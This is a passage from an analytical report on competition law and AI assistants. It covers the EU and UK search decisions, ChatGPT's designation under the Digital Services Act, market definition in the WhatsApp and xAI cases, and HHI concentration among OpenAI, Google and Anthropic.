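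The technical argument was more persuasive. The Commission divided an assistant with web access into a language model, which writes the text, and a search component, which crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks web pages. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that the search component "does not differ from that of traditional OSEs" (online search engines). One unnamed company said it was building its own search engine to handle about 80% of its traffic and would buy results for the rest. Google must therefore share data with a search engine even if that search engine is only part of a broader service.

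The CMA interpreted an AI assistant that grounds its answers as using a search engine, whereas the Commission interpreted grounding as something a search engine itself does. But the CMA was deciding what counted as part of Google's own search business, while the Commission was identifying the rivals that needed Google's data.

The Commission also agreed with the CMA that Gemini is an access point to Google Search, but it drew a different conclusion. It considers Gemini queries relevant to Google's duty to share data, but the current measures do not cover them because the Commission left the details to further talks. Google must include data from AI Mode in what it shares, but only the first query of each session.

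The Commission wants assistants included because it thinks Google's lead in search is spreading to them. It said that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant had innovative language models, but that Google's own assistants were better at finding web content because of data from Google Search. Including Claude in this list does not necessarily contradict what Anthropic had told the CMA, because a company can need search data to improve its product without seeing itself as Google's competitor in search.

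### Who can receive the data, and what they can do with it

To receive the data, a company must offer an online search service. The European Commission also requires it to:

- have provided search in the EU for at least two consecutive years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million;
- have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year;
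- be free of EU sanctions, and not be controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk;
- process the data in the European Economic Area, or ensure equivalent protection elsewhere.

An independent auditor must check the company's safeguards before it receives anything, again within six months, and then every year.

Alphabet wanted a higher user threshold. The Commission refused because Article 6(11) gives the right to "any" search engine, and admitted that a threshold of 50,000 users would still exclude some genuine newcomers. The two-year rule also seems to disadvantage older companies that are new to search. If a company founded in 2020 added web search to its assistant in 2027, it would be too old to count as a new entrant and would have to wait until 2029.

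The decision also limits how recipients use the data. They may use it to interpret queries, choose which pages to index and improve the ranking of results, including the results an assistant bases its answers on. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, build consumer profiles, improve advertising or systematically copy Google's results.

The ban on training matters because many of the likely recipients also develop language models. OpenAI, for example, could use the data to improve the system that selects web pages for ChatGPT, but not to train the model that turns those pages into an answer. That distinction is clear enough while the two systems are separate, but if a developer used one model for both jobs, an auditor might struggle to tell which one the data had improved. The Commission requires recipients to keep the data in a separate environment and forbids them to pass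 it on, which should help.

Google must also remove usernames and other identifiers, suppress queries that contain rare terms, and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The data will be at least seven days old, and each recipient can have it for up to five years. Google can charge for the extra cost of providing it plus a reasonable return, and in some cases may charge the largest recipients more.

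Google must start sharing data in January 2027, although the decision can be challenged in court. Eligibility under the EU rules depends on whether a company already provides a search service, while eligibility under the US data-sharing order depends on whether it plans to compete in or with the search markets.

On the same day, the Commission adopted a second decision that helps assistants whether or not they search the web. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes how Google must give rivals the same access to Android that its own AI services have. From July 2027, users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and let it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi.

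### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal content and other online risks. Brandstätter and Tar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* that it was the first standalone AI service the Commission would supervise directly under that law.

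The designation requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That is 32% more than the 120.4 million it had reported less than a year earlier, a figure given in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

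Both figures count people who use ChatGPT's search feature. They leave out people who use ChatGPT only to write or to answer questions from its training data.

In October 2025 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it was considering designating ChatGPT as a search engine. The legal difficulty was that ChatGPT composes answers instead of listing pages from an index. Verfassungsblog argued in February that the Commission should look at what the service does and treat it as a search engine. The Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine is similar to the one in the July decision, and also covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites.

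Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Digital Services Act's general rules for search engines since 2024. The designation added the stricter duties for very large services. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public security, minors and users' wellbeing. It must also submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a record of its advertisements.

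It is still unclear how far these duties reach beyond search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat function doesn't always search the web. OpenAI must assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one of those systems.

The designation doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which has its own tests for size and business users. But Vermeulen and Lemoine think gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine. As a gatekeeper, OpenAI could have to share ChatGPT's search data with rivals under the article that now requires Google to share its own.

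### A search engine in law but not in the market

| Decision | Legal question | Test used | Result for standalone assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK designation of Google, October 2025 | Which Google products are part of its general search business? | How Google offers them and how people use them | Gemini is outside; no ruling on other companies' assistants |
| EU search-data decision, July 2026 | Which companies can receive Google's search data? | Whether the service can search, in principle, all websites | Assistants with web search can qualify; rules on Gemini's data postponed |
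| EU designation of ChatGPT, August 2026 | Is ChatGPT a search engine large enough for stricter supervision? | A similar definition, plus 45 million monthly EU users | ChatGPT designated |

All three tests are mainly about what a service does and how people use it, whereas a relevant market depends on where users would go if another service got worse. An assistant can therefore be a search engine in law while having little effect on Google. Conversely, Amazon competes with Google for people who want to buy a blender, but it cannot meet the EU definition because it searches only its own listings.

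Google has used this difference, telling the CMA that assistants were stronger competitors than the CMA had recognised and telling the Commission that they were not search engines. Both claims could be true, because a product can take users from a search engine without being one.

For the most part, this is not a defect. The Commission wants to help services that cannot yet match Google's search results. Requiring them to prove first that users see them as good substitutes would tend to exclude the companies that most need the data. The Digital Services Act has a different purpose, which is to limit harm from online services. If ChatGPT misleads a voter about an election, the harm is the same whether or not the voter would otherwise have asked Google.

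Using categories also saves time. The Commission finished its search-data proceedings in less than six months, though it had already spent two years in talks with Alphabet. In the US case against Google, the parties are still arguing over how to define the market after six years.

Defining a market in an antitrust case, such as the Commission's case over AI assistants on WhatsApp, requires evidence of substitution, which the legal definition of a search engine cannot replace. For example, OpenAI's 159.1 million search users do not show that anyone would switch from Google to ChatGPT if Google's results got worse.

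The UK boundary between AI Mode and Gemini is harder to defend, because both products belong to Google and can answer the same question from the same search index. If Google moved a hotel comparison tool from AI Mode to the Gemini app, the tool might fall outside the UK designation even though users got the same answers. The CMA could still act if Google used its power in search to promote the tool, but it would have to justify that action separately. Google itself has to keep assessing which of its products the designation covers.

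## Testing whether AI assistants form a market of their own

In the Google litigation, market definition starts from search, and the question is whether assistants belong in the same market. In a case about a dominant assistant, the analyst would start from the assistant and ask where its users would go if it got worse. The two approaches can lead to different answers because an assistant can do much of what a search engine does and a good deal that a search engine can't.

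ChatGPT's market share depends heavily on whether AI assistants form a market of their own. ChatGPT had about 90% of a market made up only of itself and the Gemini app, based on Google's March 2025 estimates of daily queries. Adding Ahrefs's estimate of Google searches reduces that share to 8%.

### When substitution runs one way

People can use either Google or ChatGPT to learn how mortgages work. ChatGPT can also rewrite a letter to a landlord in a politer tone, while Google's ordinary results offer only templates and advice. Search is a poor substitute for most work of this kind, which Gholami and colleagues found in about a third of assistant conversations.

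Suppose a single owner of every search engine would lose 6% of its queries, mostly to assistants, if it made its results slightly worse. If its critical loss (the most it could lose before the change became unprofitable) is 4.8%, the market has to include assistants.

Now suppose that one company owned every assistant instead, with the same critical loss and the same profit on every request. It makes the answers slightly worse, with these invented results:

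| Kind of request | Before | Lost | Lost to search engines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and explanations | 400 | 32 | 28 |
| Drafting and editing | 400 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer code | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 38 | 29 |

The company loses 3.8% of its requests, which is less than the critical loss. The change is therefore not unprofitable, and assistants are a market by themselves, even though three-quarters of the lost requests go to search engines. Assistants still belong in the market when the case is about search, even though search engines don't have to be included when the case is about assistants.

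The company could do even better by making only its drafting and coding answers worse. It lost just 1% of those requests, compared with 8% of factual requests, and an assistant can usually tell the two kinds apart. Competition from Google might therefore protect people who ask factual questions, such as those about mortgages, but not people who use the assistant to write software.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) encountered a similar pattern in messaging when it investigated WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Phone companies said that WhatsApp put competitive pressure on traditional calls and texts, but not the other way round. One described "silent" SIM cards, which customers activate only because WhatsApp requires a phone number. The authority left traditional calls and texts out of the messaging market.

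Nobody has measured this asymmetry for assistants. Shi and colleagues found that households searched much less after adopting ChatGPT, which suggests they could take some questions back to Google. But people used to written answers may not want to return to a list of links. ChatGPT outages would provide some evidence if a measurement firm recorded how many users went to Google, how many went to another assistant and how many waited.

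### Grouping tasks that cannot replace each other

Someone who needs help debugging a program can't use help rewriting a letter instead, so if an investigator applied the test strictly, each task would be its own market and there would be hundreds. Courts avoid this by using cluster markets, which group products that customers buy or use together, or that the same companies sell under similar conditions.

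In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court treated commercial banking as one market, although a current account cannot replace a loan. In *ProMedica v. FTC* (2014), a US appeals court accepted a cluster of hospital services as one market but treated childbirth services as a separate market, because fewer local hospitals offered them and market shares differed.

The hospital case suggests calculating assistants' shares for each task before combining them. If ChatGPT handled 60% of drafting and 60% of coding, the analyst would lose little by combining the two. If it handled 80% of drafting and 20% of coding, and the two tasks were equal in volume, the combined share of 50% would be misleading for both.

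The other justification for a cluster is that people want one assistant for everything. In April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he expected assistants that remember their users to become harder to replace. But he also thought people might choose different assistants for office work, personal tasks and entertainment. Records of how people divide their requests among assistants would be better evidence than either prediction.

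Search engines are easy to exclude from a cluster market for AI assistants. Judge Mehta excluded Amazon from the search market because it replaces a search engine for only one purpose. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could likewise argue that a search engine replaces an assistant for only some purposes. OpenAI could reply, as Google did, that a company can face strong competition from a rival that offers only some of the same services.

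### The WhatsApp cases

Meta began adding its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. In October it banned other general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp Business interface, which companies use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and smaller assistants such as Luzia had been available through that interface. Businesses could still use AI to answer their customers.

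Under EU law, a company that dominates one market can break the rules by distorting competition in another. So neither the Italian authority nor the European Commission had to show that Meta was dominant in assistants. Both found that it was dominant in messaging, where the Italian authority estimated Meta's share at 60 to 70% of monthly users in the EU. The assistant market mattered because they expected the harm there.

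When it opened the case in July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) identified a market for AI services that answer general queries, but left the exact definition open. On 22 December, when it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy, it described the market in more detail, as covering assistants that answer many kinds of question and help with tasks such as setting reminders and managing a calendar. The market included companies that train their own models and companies, such as Luzia's owner, that build on other companies' models. The authority considered the market to cover the whole European Economic Area, because most of the main providers offer the same products throughout the area on similar terms.

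Most of the authority's evidence for a separate market compared assistants with messaging services. The two use different technology and meet different needs, and many companies offer an assistant without a messaging service. This is good evidence that Meta had combined two distinct products, but it has no bearing on whether assistants are separate from search engines. The authority did not test whether search engines are substitutes for assistants.

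The authority cited a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Android Auto, Google's software for using phone apps in cars. The Court held that when a refusal of access affects a market that is still developing, an authority has to identify that market but doesn't always have to define it precisely. This makes sense when an authority is deciding whether a dominant company has shut out rivals in a new field, but it would be much harder to justify if the authority had to calculate an assistant's market share.

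In its one comparison with search, OpenAI told the Italian authority that each additional user of an assistant is expensive to serve, whereas search engines and social media have high fixed costs but low marginal costs. This helps explain why assistants limit free use. But products with very different costs can still be close substitutes for users.

The market shares in the Italian case are also weak evidence, and Meta AI's position varies widely with the measure used. In July the authority cited a survey of 1,300 US adults in which 31% had used Meta AI in the previous year, the same figure as for ChatGPT. The survey's publisher called this a market share, but like other user totals, it counts many people twice and doesn't measure how often they use each assistant. Meta later told the authority that ChatGPT and Gemini generated 98% of web traffic to assistants. That would leave Meta AI with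 at most 2%, but web traffic excludes its use inside WhatsApp.

The European Commission investigated the same ban in the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants to WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to give them free access until the investigation ends. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) refers to a "growing market for general-purpose AI assistants". These findings are interim and require only an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm.

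In a final decision, the Commission will have to prove the violation in full. Steptoe, a law firm, expects the main questions to be whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it useful, and whether losing access would eliminate effective competition. The answers to both depend partly on how the Commission defines the assistant market. If it includes search engines, for example, excluding Luzia from WhatsApp would do less harm to competition, because people could still ask Google many of their questions.

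### The market in xAI's lawsuit

A US case against OpenAI is likely to need a more precise market definition. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. They alleged that the defendants had conspired to monopolise markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was not exclusive.

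A market limited to chatbots helps the plaintiffs because ChatGPT has a large share of it. OpenAI would benefit from a market that included search engines, and had already told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that it competed with Google's search products. Google's AI Mode would be hard to classify because it is a chatbot inside a search engine.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs settled with Apple and dropped their claims against it, but continued the case against OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, notes that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding, so Apple's departure decided nothing about the chatbot market. OpenAI wanted to see the settlement because it might undermine the remaining allegations (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The court refused, ruling that the settlement was not relevant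 to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

In the EU, regulators might be able to deal with a similar complaint without defining a market, because the Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants. But as of September 2026, the Commission had not designated any.

### Five choices about the boundary

An analyst who starts from ChatGPT has to decide which other assistants, and which versions of them, belong in the market.

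| Choice | Evidence that would decide it |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose or specialised | Where coders, lawyers and other specialist users go when their tool gets worse or more expensive |
| Free or paid | Whether subscribers move to free plans after a price rise, and whether free users subscribe when limits tighten |
| Consumer or business | Companies' tenders and security rules, and how often staff use personal accounts for work |
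| Standalone or built in | What users do when an assistant disappears from a phone or messaging app, or stops being the default |
| With or without grounding | Whether users leave when a developer switches off web search for a random group |

The WhatsApp cases concern general-purpose assistants because those are what Meta banned, but a specialised tool could still be in the same market. Programmers may regard a coding tool and a general assistant as close substitutes, while someone planning a holiday has no use for the coding tool. This is another case of one-sided substitution, so the market definition may change if the investigation starts from the coding tool.

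For ordinary consumers, free and paid versions of AI assistants probably belong in the same market. The Italian authority found no dominant way of making money from assistants. It put Meta AI, which was free, in the same market as ChatGPT and others that had both free and paid versions. If a company raised the price of its paid plan, many subscribers could use a free assistant for simple questions. The argument is weaker for heavy users, who would soon reach the free versions' message limits.

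The case for separating businesses is stronger. In its 2011 review of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, the European Commission placed consumer and business communication services in different markets. A large company may need control over staff accounts and a contract that protects its data, which a consumer plan may not provide. But a small business could easily buy consumer subscriptions, which cost only slightly less per user than ChatGPT's cheapest business plan. The market boundary may therefore depend more on the customer's size than on what the plan is called.

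The most useful evidence from the Italian case concerns assistants inside other apps. When Luzia's owner tried to move its WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, its total monthly users fell by 50 to 60%. OpenAI said that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that almost all of them used it only there. When OpenAI encouraged them to install its app, only a very small proportion did.

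Both companies wanted access to WhatsApp, so they had a reason to stress how much they needed it. Meta replied that switching between assistants costs users little or nothing, and that people use several. The Luzia figures show that many people won't follow an assistant to a new app, but not whether those people moved to another assistant on WhatsApp, went back to Google or stopped asking. Only the last outcome would suggest that an assistant inside a messaging app has no close substitute.

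The ban could provide better evidence. It was due to take effect on 15 January 2026 for assistants already on WhatsApp, but the Italian order protected access in Italy. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's WhatsApp users in Italy with those in other EU countries during the period before the Commission's order in June. They would need to record both groups' use of Meta AI, the ChatGPT app and search engines.

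Assistants built into phones raise the same issue on a larger scale. In July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants. It said that Gemini was "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices", according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. If Gemini can control other apps and a rival assistant can't, some users may not consider the rival a substitute. The order should reduce that difference, so an analyst would need to test for substitution again after Google has complied.

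Whether an assistant grounds its answers in web search is probably the least useful basis for a market boundary. ChatGPT searches the web for only some requests, so the boundary could split a single conversation between two markets. The distinction matters more for measuring competition from search engines. That competition may be much stronger for questions about today's news than for help with an essay.

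On the present evidence, the best starting point is a market for general-purpose assistants used by consumers. It would include free and paid versions, standalone and built-in assistants, and answers with or without grounding. The analyst should then test whether to add search engines, at least for factual questions, because none of these cases has settled the question.

### Whether it is too early to define the market

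One objection is that the market may not last. Google is merging its assistant with search, while other companies are putting assistants into browsers and office software. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in comments to the French competition authority that AI markets are still changing too much for regulators to assume they will develop like earlier digital platforms. It expects assistants to specialise in different uses, which would make it less likely that one company takes over the field.

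This is a good reason to put a date on the market definition and review it regularly, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because people can be harmed in a market that lasts only three years. If assistants specialise, the case for one general market also weakens, but a company could still become dominant in drafting or coding.

A narrow market can also make a company look more powerful than it is. ChatGPT's 90% share in the example at the start of this section would normally suggest a monopoly, but that figure leaves out search engines and every assistant except Gemini. In a young market, even a correct share may not reflect a company's power for long, as the Gemini app's rapid growth since 2024 suggests.

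ICLE reports that some scholars prefer to look at investment, innovation and whether small companies can raise money. These are useful signs that new products are coming, but they don't show that today's users have an alternative. Gemini's growth is also weak evidence that rivals can catch up, since Google could promote it through Android and its search engine. A new company without those advantages might have found it much harder.

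The opposite danger is tipping, where a company gains so large a lead that users and rivals can no longer challenge it. Hausfeld reports that the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, defended acting early on the grounds that authorities had moved too slowly in previous technology markets. An investigator who waits for several years of stable data may be able to define the market clearly only after it has tipped.

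The likelihood of tipping depends partly on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The Italian authority thought assistants had them, because people share their experiences and more use can improve the underlying models. ICLE considers them weaker than on earlier platforms, which seems right for most uses. ChatGPT can explain a mortgage just as well if none of your friends use it, whereas a messaging app would be useless.

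Personalisation is a more plausible cause of tipping. If an assistant has learned a user's job, family and writing style over two years, a new one may seem worse even if its model is just as good. Nobody has shown how strong this effect is, and Meta told the Italian authority that use of Meta AI on WhatsApp was falling. A developer could test the effect by letting a random group of users take their saved information to a rival and measuring how much more often they left than other users.

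Until there is better evidence, remedies that are harder to reverse should require more proof. The WhatsApp order restores terms that Meta had offered and lasts only until the final decision, so a rough market definition is probably enough. Forcing a company to sell its assistant would require a proper test of possible substitutes, including search engines.

Even temporary orders can overreach. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on drug sales. The EU court suspended them within months, finding serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and no irreparable harm, and the Commission later withdrew them. Meta has said it will challenge the WhatsApp order in the same court.

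## Assessing concentration among frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for assistant users and also sell access to their models to other businesses. Both activities require chips and data centres, which often come from other companies. A claim that AI is concentrated could refer to any of these activities, and the leading company is not the same in all of them.

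### Shares at each layer

Chip companies sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models. They reach customers mainly through assistants such as ChatGPT and through APIs, which let another company's software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

| Layer | What the figures count | Largest shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
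| AI chips | Estimates of the whole layer | Nvidia, 80% to over 90% |
| Cloud computing | Worldwide revenue | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about two-thirds together; Google alone, 15% |
| Model access for businesses | US companies' spending on APIs, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| Consumer assistants | Worldwide monthly users, May 2026 | ChatGPT 46%, Gemini 28%, Claude 10% |

Google handles about 90% of general search queries, but its share is no more than 28% in any layer where the table lists it. Anthropic leads in API sales and is a distant third in assistants. Microsoft is one of the three largest cloud companies, but its consumer assistant, Copilot, received only 0.7% of web visits to seven leading assistants in October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). That figure excludes most Copilot use, which happens inside Windows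 and Microsoft's office software.

The chip and cloud figures come from PPC Land, which took them from a brief that Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer, two technology policy specialists, filed in the Google search appeal in August 2026. The cloud figure also includes ordinary websites and databases, so it doesn't measure shares of AI computing alone.

The API figures come from a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance* explains that Menlo counted what US companies spent on models in working products and weighted the answers by customer size. A survey of businesses by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of their spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Each survey favours a company that its publisher has invested in, Anthropic in Menlo's case and OpenAI in a16z's. It is fairly safe to say that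 the same few companies lead this layer, but it is unclear which of them is first.

The table has no row for training because frontier developers train models mainly for their own use. For that layer, a more useful measure is how many months the next developer is behind the leader.

### The French authority's 84%

On 17 July 2026, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, adopted an opinion on AI agents, its term for assistants that can increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to the opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May.

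The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January. It received about 40 responses from organisations to its public consultation, interviewed companies, consulted other regulators and held a hearing in June with participants including Google and OpenAI. It also ran a small experiment to see which sources two agents used when they recommended products.

The Autorité de la concurrence's opinion does not judge anyone's conduct under competition law. The authority told respondents from the start that it would not examine the relationship between AI agents and search engines. *AI agents*, its summary in English, refers to 84% of "the market", but the French text calls it a sector, which is more accurate because nobody had tested whether these products formed a relevant market.

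The 84% also comes from outside the authority, which cites a French news report on data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Digital Today breaks the figure down into 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, and reports 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million monthly users respectively. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in each case. Sensor Tower therefore seems to have added together the users of every assistant, so a person who used both ChatGPT and Gemini in May would count twice.

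Other measures give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count that includes phone apps, and TechRadar reports one based on clicks from assistants to other websites.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
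| Clicks to other websites, April 2026 | 76.9% | 9% | – |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The counts of web visits and sessions both use data from the measurement company Similarweb. They differ so much because only about a tenth of ChatGPT's sessions are web visits, and the rest take place in its app. Depending on the count used, ChatGPT's share could be just under the 50% that usually indicates dominance in the EU, or above the 70% to 80% that US courts have generally looked for when finding monopoly power. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* warns that such data don't fit a single "market share" number.

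The worldwide total also doesn't show differences between countries. In September, ChatGPT had 68.2% of web visits in the United Kingdom and 43.5% in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead.

The French authority's main conclusion concerns growth more than size. A new company can launch an agent fairly cheaply by building on somebody else's model, but will find it much harder to reach enough users. The authority made six recommendations:

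- Regulators should apply existing law fully and try guidelines before new legislation.
- They should watch large technology companies' stakes in rival developers, users' freedom to replace a built-in agent, and the way agents rank what they recommend.
- They should keep distribution open, especially the cloud marketplaces where developers sell models. The European Commission should consider bringing those marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act.
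- Public bodies should help users compare agents and should test the technology themselves.
- Companies should let rival agents connect to their services and let users take their data elsewhere.
- The industry should develop technical standards for shopping agents openly, without one company controlling them.

This depends on whether built-in agents keep users away from other agents, not on whether the true figure is 84% or 70%.

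### Calculating the HHI

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

The three companies' 84% is enough to pass that level, however they divide it. For a given total, the sum of the squares is smallest when the shares are equal, so the minimum is

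3 × 28² = 2,352.

Any other split gives a higher total; shares of 29%, 28% and 27%, for example, give 2,354. With Sensor Tower's actual figures, the three squared shares are 2,153, 767 and 106, which add up to 3,026. Every other assistant has less than 5%, so together they can add at most about 75 points.

The same method gives at least 6,400 for chips if Nvidia has 80%, and at least 2,770 for Menlo's API figures. The score for cloud computing could be as low as about 1,560 if Amazon and Microsoft are the same size and all the other companies are tiny. So three companies can take two-thirds of a layer's revenue without the layer being highly concentrated by the US definition.

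The guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Google bought Anthropic, the increase on Sensor Tower's figures would be 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 571 points.

### What the HHI does not show

A market can have an HHI of 2,352 without a monopoly. If three companies had 28% each, none would be close to dominance on market share alone. The concern would be that they might all compete less hard, which is mainly a question for merger control.

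The calculation also assumes that assistants form a separate market, which the French authority didn't establish. Adding search engines would raise the index. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT receives 20 queries for every 100 on Google. On that figure, a market of those two services would score about 7,200, and the dominant company would be Google instead of OpenAI.

Google's position is also hard to measure because much of its AI appears inside its search engine. In an article about their brief, Ramzanali and Thayer write that more than 43% of Google searches returned an AI Overview in May 2026. PPC Land notes that another measurement firm found them on only 18% of US searches in June. Applied to Ahrefs's estimate of 13.7 billion Google searches a day, those rates give 5.9 billion or 2.5 billion AI Overviews a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025 and has grown since.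 Counting AI-written answers could therefore put Google well ahead of OpenAI or somewhat behind it. By the Sensor Tower figures, Gemini is little more than half the size of ChatGPT.

The HHI treats each company as an independent rival, but these companies have close financial ties. Google is among Anthropic's largest investors and sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Thayer argue that Google therefore gains whichever company wins. That is partly true, but Google would still earn much more if a user chose Gemini, so these ties weaken its reason to compete without removing it.

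Finally, the HHI measures concentration at one point in time. Based on web visits, the index for the seven assistants in Momentic's report fell from about 6,040 in February 2025 to about 3,970 in October 2026. Both figures are far above the 1,800 threshold, but a fall of a third in 20 months is unusual for a market with an entrenched leader. The index also doesn't show whether having fewer developers would make AI safer.

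### Defaults and user data

The search case suggests that a leading developer could keep its position by paying to be the default or by learning from more users than anyone else.

Companies that answered the French consultation thought distribution was crucial. One said the main obstacle for an assistant is often access to places where people will see it, not the ability of its model. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft has put Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta AI is inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users.

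So far, though, defaults seem to have mattered less for assistants than they did for search. ChatGPT had no phone, browser or office suite of its own when it became the largest assistant. Perplexity made a deal to be included on Samsung phones, yet visits to its website fell by 60% in the year to October 2026. Perplexity's app has more US users than its website does, so the fall in its total use may be smaller. Gemini had all of Google's distribution throughout the summer and still lost share for four months in a row.

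This may change as the products become more alike. People had a strong reason to seek out ChatGPT when nothing else was as good. The French authority observes that the underlying model sometimes no longer sets agents apart. If several assistants answer equally well, more people will probably use whichever one is already on their phone, as most people do with search engines.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute has proposed a compromise for the search appeal that would also help AI companies. Google could pay for default placement on no more than half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines. Apple would keep some of its income from Google, and a rival could bid for the other half of its iPhones. The proposal would also make it possible to measure how much the default matters, because people would be using similar phones with different default search engines.

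Search engines and AI assistants use data from their users differently. A search engine can use clicks directly to rank pages. The Autorité de la concurrence thinks assistants also improve with use, because developers can study users' requests and how satisfied they are. It adds that a developer with its own search engine has a further advantage in finding reliable pages. However, it found no sign of direct network effects.

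The shares at different layers are a rough check on this theory. If consumer conversations were essential to training a good model, Anthropic, which has few consumers, should have struggled to sell models to businesses. Even the a16z survey, which is less favourable to Anthropic than Menlo's, found that 44% of large companies used Anthropic's models in working products. Consumer conversations therefore don't seem necessary to train a competitive model, at least for business tasks such as coding. The French authority suggests that a business customer's internal documents may take their place.

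The feedback effect is probably stronger for questions about news, shops and local services, where an assistant depends on web search. Google's advantage there comes from its search engine rather than the number of people using Gemini.

### Whether search profits paid for Google's AI

Judge Mehta chose a milder remedy partly because he thought AI companies might challenge Google's search monopoly. Ramzanali and Thayer told the appeals court on 4 August 2026 that this reasoning is backwards, because the monopoly had funded Google's own AI.

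Ramzanali and Thayer trace Google's spending on AI back to 2011, when the company set up its first deep-learning team. It bought the start-up DNNresearch for $44 million in 2013 and the AI laboratory DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017 eight of its employees published the transformer, the design that today's language models are built on. Ramzanali and Thayer argue that search supplied, and still supplies, the money, computing power and data for this work. The Department of Justice (2025) had made a related claim in the trial court, attributing Google's advantage in generative AI to search.

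Search profits almost certainly paid for much of this work. But Google would have earned large profits from search even without the unlawful contracts, since Mehta found that the quality of its search engine had also contributed to its success. Nobody has worked out how much of the money came from breaking the law. Some of the spending also helped Google's rivals. Google published the transformer design, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and Ilya Sutskever, who joined Google when it bought DNNresearch, later co-founded OpenAI.

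The brief also uses Menlo's figures to show that AI is already concentrated, with 88% of API revenue going to three companies, including 21% to Google. The 21% is Google's share of what US businesses spend on using models through an API, not its share of AI overall. It leaves out the Gemini app, AI Overviews, AI Mode and all other uses of Google's models inside its own products.

If anything, the 21% counts against the brief's argument. Google had more money, chips and data than Anthropic or OpenAI and still came third, which suggests that a company can't simply buy a lead in the business market with search profits. The consumer side, where Google can place Gemini in products that people already use, is better evidence for Ramzanali and Thayer.

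They also argue that no US antitrust decision has excused a monopoly because the company had entered a new market where it was weaker. That seems right, but Judge Mehta didn't excuse Google's monopoly. He found Google liable and considered AI when choosing the remedy, where the law gives him more discretion.

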